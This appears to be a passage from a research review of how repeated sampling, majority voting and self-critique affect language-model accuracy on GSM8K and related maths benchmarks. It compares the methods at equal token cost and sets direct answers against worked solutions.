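No published study appears to have resampled both forced direct answers and worked solutions from Llama 2 chat or Mistral-Instruct on GSM8K and compared them. Several groups measured gains of 25 to 50 points for these models in 2023 and early 2024, using one reply per question. Results for the Mistral base model suggest that voting across samples would make the gains larger, but this is only a guess for the chat models, especially Llama-2-70B-chat, whose worked solutions were already right more than half the time.

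### If any correct reply counts

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) found in *Large Language Monkeys* that coverage, the share of problems that at least one sampled reply solves, kept rising over four orders of magnitude in the number of samples. On a set of real software bugs, a coding model's coverage rose from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250. Those attempts were useful because a program could test whether the bug was gone.

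Grade-school maths has no such test. Outside a benchmark nobody has the reference answer, so coverage is only an upper limit on what a good method of choosing among replies could achieve. Mirzaei showed each model eight of its own solutions and asked it to pick the best. Qwen2.5 1.5B scored 71.3% this way on GSM8K, but taking the most common answer among the same eight solutions scored 79.3%. The gap was 5.3 points for the 3-billion-parameter model and 2.0 points for the 7-billion-parameter one, and the 2.0-point gap could be due to chance.

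Extra attempts also help less on long problems. *GSM-∞* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) generates grade-school-style problems that can require any number of operations. On its hard set, Qwen2.5 7B's accuracy first fell below half at 7 operations and below a tenth at 19. The benefit of repeated sampling, done as in Brown and colleagues, faded as the problems got longer. Each doubling of the number of attempts raised the overall score by roughly the same small amount. Llama 3.1 8B behaved the same way.

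A simple calculation shows why the benefit fades. Assume a model gets each step right 90% of the time, independently.

| Steps | One attempt (%) | At least one of ten attempts right (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 66 | 100 |
| 10 | 35 | 99 |
| 20 | 12 | 73 |
| 40 | 1 | 14 |

Ten attempts help little on very short problems, where accuracy is already high, but greatly on medium ones. On long problems, correct solutions are so rare that ten attempts usually produce none. Li and colleagues saw the rising part of this pattern with GPT-3.5 on made-up arithmetic problems of one to eight steps, where the gain from 40 votes grew with the number of steps. The gain also grew with the size of the numbers up to a point, then shrank when the numbers got very large.

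Zhou and colleagues count 2 to 12 operations in GSM8K problems, and mostly 3 or 4, which is within the range where resampling worked solutions helps. Resampling may help less when the model answers directly. If it must do all the operations internally, a four-step problem may be as far beyond it as a much longer one is with written steps, and most of the correct answers gained from extra attempts would then be lucky guesses.

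### At equal token cost

Many methods are reported to beat ordinary step-by-step prompting by having the model plan, criticise its own answer or debate with copies of itself, but they also use many more tokens. *Reasoning in Token Economies* (2024) compared such methods on equal budgets and found that taking a majority vote over ordinary step-by-step solutions was highly competitive. Mirzaei points out that this study used only 100 questions per dataset and gave no confidence intervals, so chance could account for many of the differences.

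Mirzaei's own version compared seven methods on Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, and four of those methods on the 7-billion model, using 150 questions each from GSM8K and the harder MATH set. For every method, Mirzaei counted all the tokens the model generated, then estimated how well a majority vote would do with the same number of tokens. The comparisons used the same questions for both sides and allowed for some differences looking large by chance when many are tested.

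No method was reliably better than voting in any of the 36 comparisons. Ten comparisons showed a method doing reliably worse, and the other 26 were inconclusive. The methods that did reliably worse all had the model inspect its own work. On GSM8K, for example, Qwen2.5 7B scored 88.7% after three rounds of criticising and rewriting its answer, against 92.3% for voting using the same 1,374 tokens, a difference of 3.6 points (95% interval 0.9 to 6.9). The test could usually detect only differences of about five or six points or more, so the inconclusive results don't rule out small benefits.

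The votes themselves became expensive quickly:

| Model | One reply (%) | Vote of 16 (%) | Tokens for one reply | Tokens for 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 70.1 | 80.9 | 297 | 4,749 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 84.4 | 89.0 | 300 | 4,799 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 90.1 | 93.4 | 285 | 4,560 |

In each case, 16 votes removed about a third of the errors. That is a decent improvement for the smallest model but a poor one for the largest, which gained 3.3 points from 16 times the tokens.

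Every method in Mirzaei's study produced worked steps, so the results compare ways of using tokens on worked solutions but don't show whether direct answers would be a better use of them. The best evidence on that comes from Wang and Zhou's test of base Mistral-7B, where a vote over ten replies without a request for steps scored 12.9% and one greedy reply with the request scored 17.5%. The comparison isn't exact because the ten short replies may have used fewer tokens in total, and a larger vote might have scored slightly higher.

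Kurtulush measured Qwen2.5 7B's accuracy at 23.1% with direct answers and 91.1% with steps. A majority vote over any number of direct answers would match one worked solution only if the correct number were the model's most common direct answer on about 91% of the questions. Nobody has published that share, but voting added three points for base Mistral-7B, which suggests that the share is far lower.
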